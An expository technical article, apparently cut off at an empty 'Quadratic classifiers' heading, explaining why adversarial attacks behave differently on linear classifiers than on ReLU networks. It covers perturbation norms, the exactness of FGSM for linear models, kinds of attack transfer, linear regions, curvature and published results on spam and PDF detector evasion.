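# Why nonlinear neural classifiers can respond differently to adversarial attacks than linear models do

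## Background on classifiers, adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input, usually a small one, that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. For example, adding a few words to a spam email can get it past a filter. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) shows an image network labeling a redbone hound as a hand blower after a change to the pixels too slight to notice. Such attacks work both on linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence, and on neural networks, which pass the input through layers of nonlinear units. The most damaging direction of change is the same for every input of a class in a linear classifier, but differs from one input to the next in a neural network. A change computed for a linear model, or an attack method suited to one, can therefore fail against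 a network that other attacks defeat easily.

### Models, gradients and budgets

A linear classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers called features, such as word counts or pixel brightnesses. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks the label from the sign of the total, f(x) = w·x + b. With weights (2, −1) and constant −0.5, the input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is labeled positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label switches. In this example, it is the straight line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5. With more than two features, it is a flat hyperplane.

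A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network has hidden units between the input and the score. Each unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), so the network's score is a piecewise linear function of the input. Two hidden units are enough to produce a decision boundary that no linear classifier can. For example, the network g(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 0.5 scores 0.5 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −0.5 at (1, 1). Its boundary consists of two parallel lines with the negative class between them.

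The loss measures how badly a prediction misses the true label. A common choice for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the true class. For a positive input (y = +1), the loss is 0.47 at a score of 0.5 and 0.97 at a score of −0.5. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack changes the input to raise it. The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss grows as each feature increases, so it points in the direction of steepest increase. For the linear classifier above, the gradient at (1, 1) is about (−0.76, 0.38), so lowering the first feature and raising the second increases the loss. The gradient points in the same direction at every other positive input, though its length may differ.

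An attacker also needs a measure of how large a change is. The 2-norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the max norm is the largest change to any single feature, so the perturbation (−0.3, 0.4) measures 0.5 in the 2-norm and 0.4 in the max norm. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains that, for images, the 2-norm stays small when many pixels change a little, while the max norm caps the change to each pixel without limiting how many pixels change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier mislabels because of a perturbation within the budget. Adding (−0.3, 0.4) to (1, 1) gives (0.7, 1.4), which the linear classifier scores at −0.5, so the label flips. This perturbation is within a budget of 0.5 in the 2-norm but exceeds a budget of 0.3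 in the max norm.

Attackers commonly either look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, or fix a maximum perturbation size and look for the perturbation δ within it that maximises the loss of f at x + δ. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) argue that the smallest perturbation is a good measure of a model's sensitivity but a poor test of its security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the boundary. To test security, they recommend attacks that make the model err as confidently as possible, repeated with increasing maximum perturbation sizes.

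Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the weights and relies on the model's answers to queries or on a surrogate, a separate model used to compute perturbations intended for the target. Biggio and Roli also describe a gray-box setting, where the attacker knows, for instance, the features and the type of model but not the training data or the weights. They doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target, because someone attacking an image classifier at least knows that its features are pixels.

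### From spam filters to gradient attacks

Spam filters were among the first targets of adversarial attacks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, attacked a naive Bayes filter, which is a linear classifier because it adds up a log-odds value for each word and compares the total with a threshold. Their simulated spammer knew the model and could add up to 20 words to each message. The best strategy was to work down a single ranked list, starting with the words most typical of legitimate mail. This raised the number of spam emails the filter missed from 94 to 481, which was every spam email in the collection. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, then considered attackers who don't know the classifier, and gave efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering a linear one well enough to attack it. Nonlinear models later appeared more resistant. Šrndić and Laskov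 (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, evaded a linear support vector machine (SVM) by repeatedly adding the feature with the most negative weight. The same attack failed against an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its closeness to training examples. They next took the test file that the model rated most confidently benign and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious ones. The linear SVM's accuracy fell to about 50%, while the number of files the RBF model missed rose only from 28 to 30. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this resistance to the model's nonlinear transformation, but acknowledged that they had no rigorous explanation for it.

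Attacks designed for nonlinear models showed that these models could also be evaded. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 and included Šrndić and Laskov as authors, used the gradient of the model under attack. The algorithm takes a small step that lowers the "malicious" score, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and pulls the input back if it exceeds the permitted distance. It evaded linear SVMs, RBF SVMs and neural networks, though the networks required an addition to the method. Attacking a surrogate trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as attacking the real model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues developed a similar attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) while trying to understand what image networks learn. They searched for the smallest pixel changes that would alter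 a label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found changes that a person can hardly see. Biggio and Roli, who helped build the gradient attack, call the earlier belief in nonlinear robustness wrong, because surviving an attack aimed at something else does not show how a model would fare against a stronger attack aimed at it. Results on PDF detectors support their view. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016) reports evasive variants of all 500 malicious files tried against two detectors, one of them Hidost, a descendant of the 2013 system.

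### Three meanings of transfer

The claim that an attack "transfers" from one model to another can mean three things, and evidence for one does not settle whether the others are true.

Transfer usually means same-input transfer, in which a perturbed input computed on one model also fools a second model without adjustment. It can be more successful in one direction than the other. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a weakly regularised linear classifier (one whose training did little to keep its weights small) and fed them to two networks with two hidden layers each. The networks misclassified 2% and 3.9% of these examples, while the linear classifier misclassified 28.9% and 38.2% of the examples computed on the networks.

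Same-direction transfer is looser, requiring only that the perturbation's direction fool both models at some distance, which may differ between them. Perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues computed on one network fooled another network 26.2% of the time at their original size, and 98% of the time when stretched to a root-mean-square change of 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). Counting only same-input successes would have missed most of what the two networks had in common. With no cap on distance, however, the test is very lenient for a linear target, because half of all directions lower the score and any direction that does so will eventually cross the flat boundary. This is not guaranteed for a network. In the two-unit network above, a move from (0, 1) along (−0.3, 0.4) raises the score for as long as it continues.

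Same-method transfer means that a procedure for computing attacks works on both models when the attacker runs it afresh on each. The two-unit network shows that a method can work at two points even when neither the perturbation nor its direction transfers between them. The perturbation (−0.3, 0.4) carries (1, 0) over the boundary but pushes (0, 1) deeper into the positive class. The gradient at (0, 1) points opposite to the gradient at (1, 0), so an attacker who recomputes it gets (0.3, −0.4), a perturbation of the same size that changes the label of (0, 1).

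Attack methods can fail to transfer too, and an early case comes from the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to evade their linear SVMs. Against neural networks, plain gradient descent stalled on most malicious files, because a network's score can be almost flat far from the decision boundary, which leaves the search no slope to follow. The networks therefore seemed much more robust than the SVMs. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards typical legitimate files, the search could move and evasion became much more frequent, so most of the apparent robustness had come from the search procedure.

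### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting networks to respond differently runs as follows:

1. A linear classifier has one best attack direction for each class, fixed by its weights once the attacker has chosen a norm.
2. A neural network's best attack direction varies with the input.
3. A perturbation, or a direction, that defeats a linear classifier may therefore miss a network.
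4. Tests that assume linear behaviour can therefore overstate a network's robustness.

Premise 1 follows from algebra, because the gradient of w·x + b is w at every x. In practice, when Biggio and colleagues attacked their linear PDF detectors, the algorithm kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the limit, before moving on to the keyword with the next largest weight. Dalvi's spammer likewise had a single ranked list of words.

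Premise 2 is less certain. It holds for the two-unit network, but that network was designed to illustrate it. How much the best attack direction varies between real inputs in a trained network, within a realistic perturbation budget, is an empirical question. The main objection to the argument concerns this premise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. If this is true for a given network and budget, the best direction varies little between inputs, which greatly weakens premise 2 and the rest of the argument in that case.

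The "may" in premise 3 also matters, because attacks on linear models do sometimes fool networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made against a weakly regularised linear classifier rarely fooled two networks, while examples made against a heavily regularised one, trained on the same task, fooled them 48.1% and 47% of the time. The perturbations for the heavily regularised classifier were larger, which probably explains part of the gap.

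Evaluators usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack within the same budget can only lower it. An evaluator who transfers perturbations from a linear surrogate, or who computes the gradient once and uses the whole budget along it, assumes that the target behaves roughly linearly. If it doesn't, the reported figure can be far higher than the true robustness, as it was for the RBF detector that missed only two more files in 5,000.

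This argument is about which attacks work. It does not show that neural networks are safer than linear classifiers, since a network that resists one attack can be fragile under another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* objects to treating adversarial examples as a flaw specific to deep learning, because linear classifiers have the same problem. Szegedy and colleagues attacked both kinds of model directly and recorded the average smallest distortion that changed the label. As a root-mean-square change per pixel, this was 0.062 for the weakly regularised linear classifier, 0.14 for the heavily regularised one, and 0.058 for one of the networks. That network had been almost unaffected by the weakly regularised classifier's adversarial examples, yet it was slightly easier to fool when attacked directly.

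## The exact attack on a linear classifier

An attacker who knows a linear classifier's weights can compute the strongest perturbation directly. Suppose the classifier labels x positive, meaning that the score f(x) = w·x + b is above zero. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score to w·(x + δ) + b = f(x) + w·δ. The attacker controls only w·δ and wants to make it as negative as the limit on the size of δ allows.

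### The best perturbation in each norm

If the budget ε limits the 2-norm of δ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·δ ≥ −ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the 2-norm of the weights. No perturbation within the budget can therefore lower the score by more than ε‖w‖₂. The best attack is δ = −εw/‖w‖₂, which points directly opposite the weight vector and lowers the score by exactly that much, because w·w = ‖w‖₂².

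Under a max-norm budget of ε, each feature can change by up to ε independently of the others. The attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises every feature that has a negative weight by ε, so the perturbation is δ = −ε·sign(w). This reduces the score by ε|wᵢ| for each feature i and by ε‖w‖₁ in total, where the 1-norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) proves both results using Hölder's inequality for the max norm.

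The same inequality covers other norms. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) states that a budget of ε in the p-norm can shift the output by ε‖w‖_q, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, meaning 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the budget limits the 1-norm of δ, which is the total change across all features, the best attack changes only the feature with the largest weight. The attack on linear PDF detectors had this pattern, adding one keyword repeatedly until its count reached the limit.

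Setting the largest possible drop equal to the score and solving for ε gives the distance from x to the decision boundary. *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives the same distances for the 2-norm and the max norm by finding the nearest point on the boundary. The table applies the formulas to the earlier classifier with weights (2, −1) and constant −0.5, at the input (1, 1), where the score is 0.5.

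| Norm of the budget | Largest drop in score | Distance to the boundary | Smallest perturbation that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | ε‖w‖₂ = 2.236ε | 0.224 | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| Max norm | ε‖w‖₁ = 3ε | 0.167 | (−0.167, 0.167) |
| 1-norm | ε × largest weight = 2ε | 0.25 | (−0.25, 0) |

The perturbation (−0.3, 0.4) from the previous section lowered this score by 1, but in each of these norms, a different perturbation of the same size lowers it more. The best attack with the same 2-norm (0.5) lowers the score by 1.118, and the best attack with the same max norm (0.4) lowers it by 1.2.

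None of the formulas for the direction of δ contains the input x, so one perturbation lowers the score of every positive input by the same amount, and its reverse raises the score of every negative input by that amount. Inputs differ only in how far they must move to cross the decision boundary. With a max-norm budget of ε, the perturbation −ε·sign(w) flips every positive input that scores below ε‖w‖₁, and no perturbation within the budget can flip the rest.

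The premise needs two qualifications. First, real features often have a limited range; a black pixel, for example, cannot get darker. Under a max-norm budget, the attacker still pushes each pixel in the same direction but stops at the end of its range, so the size of a pixel's change can differ between inputs even though the signs do not conflict. Second, the premise assumes two classes. A linear model with ten classes has a flat boundary between each pair, and each boundary has its own best attack direction, so the attacker must also work out which wrong class is easiest to reach.

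### Why one gradient step is enough

For the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), the gradient with respect to the input is

−y · σ(−y·f(x)) · w, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The factor σ(−y·f(x)) is always positive, so it affects only the gradient's length. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and adds ε times its sign to the input. Taking the sign removes the positive factor, so the perturbation is −yε·sign(w), which is exactly the best max-norm perturbation derived above.

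Iterative attacks are no stronger than FGSM on a linear classifier. Projected gradient descent (PGD), like the attack of Biggio and colleagues, takes many small steps within the budget. The gradient has the same sign pattern at every step, so PGD ends at the same point as FGSM, or short of it if the steps are too few or too small. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) note that most refinements to adversarial training developed for deep learning try to find better perturbations, and that these refinements do not improve on FGSM for linear models.

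FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier, even though the straight-line estimate of the loss is inexact. At (1, 1) with a max-norm budget of 0.3, the loss starts at 0.474. The tangent plane gives an estimate of 0.814 after the attack, but the true value is 0.913 because the loss curves upwards as the score falls. The logistic loss always rises when the score of a positive input falls, so the attacker only needs to find the lowest score, and FGSM does this exactly because the score is linear.

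### The worst-case loss for logistic regression

Because the best perturbation is known, so is the worst loss an attacker can cause. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Write the worst case as the maximum of ln(1 + e^(−y(w·(x + δ) + b))) over all δ with max norm at most ε.
2. Move the maximum inside the logarithm and the exponential. Both are increasing functions, so the δ that maximises the exponent also maximises the loss. This leaves the maximum of −y·w·δ to compute.
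3. Replace that maximum with ε‖w‖₁. The label y drops out because the attacker can reverse every sign in δ at no cost.

The result is

ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

For the example above, the exponent is −0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.4, which gives the loss of 0.913. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) contains the same derivation for any p-norm, with the dual norm of the weights in place of the 1-norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gave an early version for the max norm, but its printed formula multiplies the 1-norm term by the label, which would make the attack reduce the loss on negative examples. The version above is correct for both classes. Feng and Paudice (2026) also use it, without the constant b, in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*.

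The formula resembles L1 weight decay, a common way to keep weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, except that here the 1-norm is inside the loss. Suppose an example scores 10 on the correct side and ε‖w‖₁ is 2. The worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(−8)), or about 0.0003, so the penalty adds almost nothing. Weight decay would add the same penalty for those weights however confident the model became. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* therefore describes weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training, though it notes that adversarial training makes underfitting worse in a model that already underfits.

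Training on the worst-case loss changes which weights the model learns. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent, with any constant step size, turns the weight vector towards the direction that separates the perturbed data by the widest margin, provided that a linear classifier can separate the data under every allowed perturbation. One of their datasets has two positive points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and a budget of 1/4. The widest-margin direction is proportional to (2, 1) without an attacker but is (1, 0) with one, because the attacker can reduce the first point's second feature to zero. Adversarial training changes the best attack direction for each class and can make the attack less damaging, but that direction is still the same for every input in the class.

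### From 784 pixels to MNIST

An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, so ‖w‖₁ = 78.4, and an image scores 5, which logistic regression converts to a 99.3% probability of the positive class. The boundary is 5/78.4 = 0.064 away in the max norm, so changing each pixel by about 6% of its range is enough to reach it. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the attacker can lower the score by 7.84, to −2.84. The probability then falls to 5.5%, and the loss rises from 0.007 to 2.90.

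Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. The attack shifts the score √784 = 28 times as much because every pixel's change moves it in the same direction.

The choice of norm can also reverse a comparison between models, or create a difference where another norm shows none. For example, a second classifier with weights of ±0.4 on 49 pixels and zero on the others also has a ‖w‖₂ of 2.8, so an image that scores 5 is as far from the boundary in the 2-norm as before. But its ‖w‖₁ is only 19.6, so the max-norm distance is 0.255, four times as large as the first classifier's. This is why max-norm adversarial training tends to favour sparse weights. Ribeiro and colleagues point this out when they compare it with the lasso, a regression method that penalises the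 1-norm.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested the attack on MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean test images. After FGSM with a max-norm budget of 0.25, it misclassified 99%. The attack added one fixed pattern to every 3 and subtracted it from every 7. Accuracy under an attack is normally only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. The model's true robust accuracy at this budget is therefore 1%, as long as the attacker may push pixels outside the 0-to-1 range.

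A budget of 0.25 produces changes that are easy to see. The paper argues that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank, so people can still read the digits and a classifier should be able to as well. At the same budget, the attack raised the error of a ten-class linear model to 99.9%.

### Do more pixels make a linear classifier more fragile?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes such results to the number of features. If a classifier has n weights with an average absolute value of m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and a max-norm attack shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n even when ε is fixed. In the example with weights of ±0.1, changing each pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, moves the score by 0.31. With 40,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the same change would move the score by 15.7. The paper concludes that a simple linear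 model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this argument leaves out the growth of the clean score w·x, which is also a sum over n features. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows, they argue, the clean score also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the shift and the score stays constant.

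To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. They then measured how large a perturbation along the weights had to be to make each SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits. The perturbation needed a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Although the large images had 51 times as many pixels, the root-mean-square change per pixel barely differed, at 0.164 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones.

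They also built a problem on which, by their account, a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. Attacking a black image turns its right half grey at the boundary and then white, at which point a person would also assign it to the other class. With equal weights on the right half, the max-norm distance to the boundary is 0.5, half the brightness range, at any resolution.

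Whether this classifier has adversarial examples depends partly on the definition. Tanay and Griffin reflect each image across the decision boundary and count the classifier as free of adversarial examples if every reflected image is a genuine member of the other class. A definition based only on the size of the perturbation would still count a change slightly above 0.5 per pixel as adversarial. But the example does show that linearity and many dimensions are not enough to make small perturbations dangerous, since this classifier has 10,000 inputs and small perturbations don't change its predictions.

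The objection is weaker as a general rule, because the clean score grows in proportion to n only when each added pixel contributes, on average, as much to the correct side as the existing ones. Enlarging a digit has this effect because the new pixels have similar values and weights to their neighbours. When the contributions wᵢxᵢ have mixed signs, they largely cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of n. The attack's contributions all have the same sign, so its effect grows faster than the clean score as n increases.

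*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) analyses a case of this kind, a single untrained linear unit with random weights. Standard initialisation makes the typical weight shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so that the size of the output does not depend on n. The attack's shift is then about ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n, which corrects the linear growth in the original dimension argument, where the weights were fixed. But the result also weakens the objection, because the shift still grows with n while the clean output stays the same size. Going from 784 to 40,000 inputs makes the attack about seven times as strong relative to the score.

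Training a linear classifier does not necessarily remove the problem seen in a random unit. Suppose each of n features equals 2y/√n plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, where y is +1 or −1 for the two classes, and the classifier gives every feature a weight of 1. The average score of a positive input is 2√n and its standard deviation is √n, so the error rate is 2.3% whatever the value of n. An attack that changes each feature by ε shifts the score by εn, so it cancels the average score when ε is 2/√n, which is 0.071 with 784 features and 0.01 with 40,000. In this example, extra dimensions make an equally accurate classifier more fragile, because it relies on many weak features and the attacker can overwhelm each one.

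Ribeiro and Schön give a more extreme version for linear regression, in which adding features drives the prediction error on clean data to zero while the error under a max-norm attack grows without limit. They shrink the features as their number rises, to keep the 2-norm of the input constant, so a fixed max-norm budget becomes larger relative to each feature. They show that the result depends heavily on this scaling and on the norm. In one of their simulations, adding features made a regression model more vulnerable to max-norm attacks and less vulnerable to 2-norm attacks. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) also notes that extra features can help or hurt, and that they hurt when training keeps the 2-norm of the weights small but the attack is bounded in the max norm.

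The effect of dimension therefore depends on the weights the model learns, which can differ greatly on nearly the same data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black, half-white images with pure noise. An SVM with suitable regularisation kept almost the same weights and had only very weak adversarial examples. An SVM without regularisation fitted every noisy training image, and its weight vector turned to about 87 degrees from the line joining the average images of the two classes. Barely visible perturbations could then fool it, although the images still had 10,000 pixels and the classifier was still linear.

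## What a hidden layer changes

A hidden layer lets the gradient change direction from one input to another, as in the earlier two-unit example. Within each linear piece of the network, however, much of the algebra for linear classifiers still applies.

### Linear regions

At any given input, each hidden unit is either active, meaning that it passes on its weighted sum z, or inactive, meaning that it outputs zero. The activation pattern lists which units are active. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, in which the whole network reduces to one linear map:

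1. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.
2. Active units pass their sums on and inactive units contribute nothing, which amounts to multiplying each sum by 1 or 0.
3. The next layer takes weighted sums of the results. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum of the input features, so this layer also depends linearly on the input as long as the pattern stays the same.
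4. The same reasoning applies to every later layer and to the output.

In a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃, the gradient of the score is A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The weights are fixed after training, but D₁ and D₂ depend on the input, so the gradient does too.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. The first layer outputs h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂) and h₃ = max(0, −x₂). The second outputs u₁ = max(0, −h₁ + h₂ − h₃), u₂ = h₂ and u₃ = h₃, and the score is u₁ − u₂ + u₃.

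- At (1, 2), the first layer gives (1, 2, 0) and the second gives (1, 2, 0), so the score is −1. Near this point u₁ = x₂ − x₁ and u₂ = x₂, so the score equals −x₁ and its gradient is (−1, 0).
- At (2, 1), the first layer gives (2, 1, 0). The sum inside u₁ is now −1, so that unit is inactive and the second layer gives (0, 1, 0). The score is again −1, but near this point it equals −x₂ and its gradient is (0, −1).

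The two activation patterns differ in only one unit, but the gradients at the two points are perpendicular. If we add 1.5 to the score, the network classifies both points as positive, each with a score of 0.5. The negative class is then the region where x₁ and x₂ both exceed 1.5. The perturbation (0.6, 0) moves (1, 2) into that region but does not change the score of (2, 1), and (0, 0.6) does the same with the two points swapped. No single perturbation with a 2-norm of at most 0.6 flips both points, but (0.6, 0.6), which has a max norm of 0.6, does. Whether two inputs with different gradients share a successful perturbation can therefore depend on the norm.

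The number of regions is a poor guide to how much the gradient varies. The example has seven activation patterns but only three distinct linear maps (−x₁, −x₂ and the constant 0). Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard once it has two hidden layers, so there is probably no fast test that works for every network. Researchers instead measure how the gradient changes around particular inputs.

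The constant map matters for attacks because its gradient is zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) illustrates linear regions with a toy loan model whose approval score is max(0, −1.7 × age + income + 3), with income in thousands of dollars. In the example, an applicant's income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. The score stays at zero until the applicant is about 23, then climbs. At age 20 the gradient is zero, so it does not show that a higher income would eventually lead to approval.

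### Curvature and the size of the step

While a perturbation stays within one region, the tangent plane to the score is exact, and a one-step gradient attack on a two-class network is as good as it is on a linear classifier. Once the perturbation crosses into other regions, the slope can change. A second-order expansion of the loss J approximates the effect of a perturbation r:

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr.

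Here g is the gradient at x, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first two terms describe the tangent plane, which is all a one-step attack uses. The third term adds curvature.

For a single feature with gradient g = 1, a second derivative of −8 and a budget of 0.25, the tangent plane predicts that a full step raises the loss by 0.25. The curvature term is ½ × (−8) × 0.25² = −0.25, so the full step leaves the loss unchanged. Half a step raises it by 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625, the most any step can. An attack that takes small steps and recomputes the gradient would stop near this point, because the gradient is zero there and changes sign beyond it.

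Curvature can also help the attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, use the same expansion to bound the smallest perturbation that raises the loss by an amount c. If the largest eigenvalue of H is a positive number ν, they prove that this perturbation has a 2-norm of at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

The bound shrinks as ν grows. It is exact when g points along the direction of greatest curvature, which is always the case with one feature. The table compares three losses with the same gradient, and hence the same tangent plane.

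| Second derivative | Gain from a step of 0.125 | Gain from a step of 0.25 | Smallest step that raises the loss by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0625 | 0 | None |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.155 |

With many features, curvature can also change the gradient's direction. After a perturbation r, the gradient is approximately g + Hr. If g = (1, 0) and H has zeros on its diagonal and 4s elsewhere, a step of (0.25, 0) changes the gradient to (1, 1), 45 degrees from its original direction. A linear classifier's logistic loss is also curved, but Hr is always a multiple of w, so the gradient stays parallel to w.

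In a ReLU network, the Hessian of the score is zero inside each region because the score bends only at the borders between regions, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out. They therefore estimate curvature by dividing the difference between the gradients at two nearby inputs by the distance between the inputs. In the network of Stargalla and colleagues, the slope of the score along the path from (1, 2) to (2, 1) changes from −0.71 to 0.71 over a distance of 1.41. This method gives a second derivative of 1, although the exact second derivative is zero at both ends.

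### Flat steps and the Bernoulli model

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to linear behaviour, but also notes that a network can represent functions that a linear model cannot. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as desired. It can therefore be constant around each training point and still give different outputs for different training points. A linear model cannot do this, because a linear function that is constant around one point is constant everywhere.

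With one feature, two hidden units are enough to make a classifier's output constant around each training point. Suppose the training points are −1 and 1. The function 2max(0, x + 0.5) − 2max(0, x − 0.5) − 1 equals −1 for every x below −0.5 and 1 for every x above 0.5, and rises steeply in between. This adds no robustness here, because the decision boundary is at 0, the same as for the linear classifier f(x) = x. It helps when a model has many features and applies this function to each one before adding the results. If every feature is −1 or 1 and the attacker can change each by less than 0.5, the function removes every change, so the small changes cannot add up as they do in a linear classifier.

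Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove how much this can matter. In their Bernoulli model, each class has an unknown pattern of d features, all −1 or 1, and the two patterns are opposites. Each feature of an example matches the pattern of its class with probability ½ + τ and has the opposite sign otherwise. When τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), three results hold or fail depending on the type of classifier:

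- **Without an attacker, one example is enough.** The linear classifier whose weights are that example multiplied by its label has, with high probability, an error rate of at most 1%.
- **With an attacker, linear classifiers need many examples.** Set τ = c₁d^(−1/4), draw the pattern at random and choose a max-norm budget ε below 3τ. Any method that learns a linear classifier from n examples then has an expected error under attack of at least ½ − γ if n ≤ c₂ε²γ²d/log(d/γ), for any γ between 0 and ½.
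- **With a threshold, one example is enough again.** If the classifier first replaces each feature by its sign, the weights from a single example give, with high probability, an error of at most 1% under attack for any ε below 1.

For budgets of the same order as τ, the number of examples that a linear classifier needs grows at least as fast as √d/log d. With a budget above 3τ, no linear classifier achieves a small error under attack, however much data it is trained on. As in the earlier example with many weak features, the attacker can change each feature by more than its average lean towards the correct class, which here is only 2τ. The threshold prevents this because a change smaller than 1 never alters the sign of a feature that is −1 or 1.

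*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyses the case τ = 0.01. The sum of 40,000 features averages 800 for the positive class, with a standard deviation of about 200, so classifying by the sign of the sum gets about 3 examples in 100,000 wrong. An attacker with a budget of ½ per feature can lower the sum by 20,000. Rounding each feature to −1 or 1 before summing undoes the attack and restores the original error rate. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier's error at this budget stays above a fixed constant, however many features there are.

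Both results depend on the features being binary. In a second model, where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method needs many more examples to produce a robust classifier, linear or nonlinear. Nakkiran also constructs a task where a simple classifier is perfectly accurate without an attacker, while a robust classifier exists but takes exponentially long to run.

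Real images show the same dependence on the data. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed channels, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). Subtracting the second from the first gives a step that is flat for both nearly blank and nearly full pixels. With this layer, the network needed far fewer training examples to reach a given robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, it came close to the best robustness then known, with no change to the training method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, thresholding made no significant difference, as expected, since pixels in photographs take many intermediate values. The robust accuracies were measured with a 20-step PGD attack, so unlike the theorems, they don't cover every attack within the budget.

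A threshold can also act on combinations of pixels. *Feature Purification* (2020) studies data that mix hidden patterns and shows that small perturbations fool every linear classifier even when the clean data are perfectly separable. A classifier that ignores any pattern whose strength is below a threshold withstands much larger perturbations.

### Quadratic classifiers

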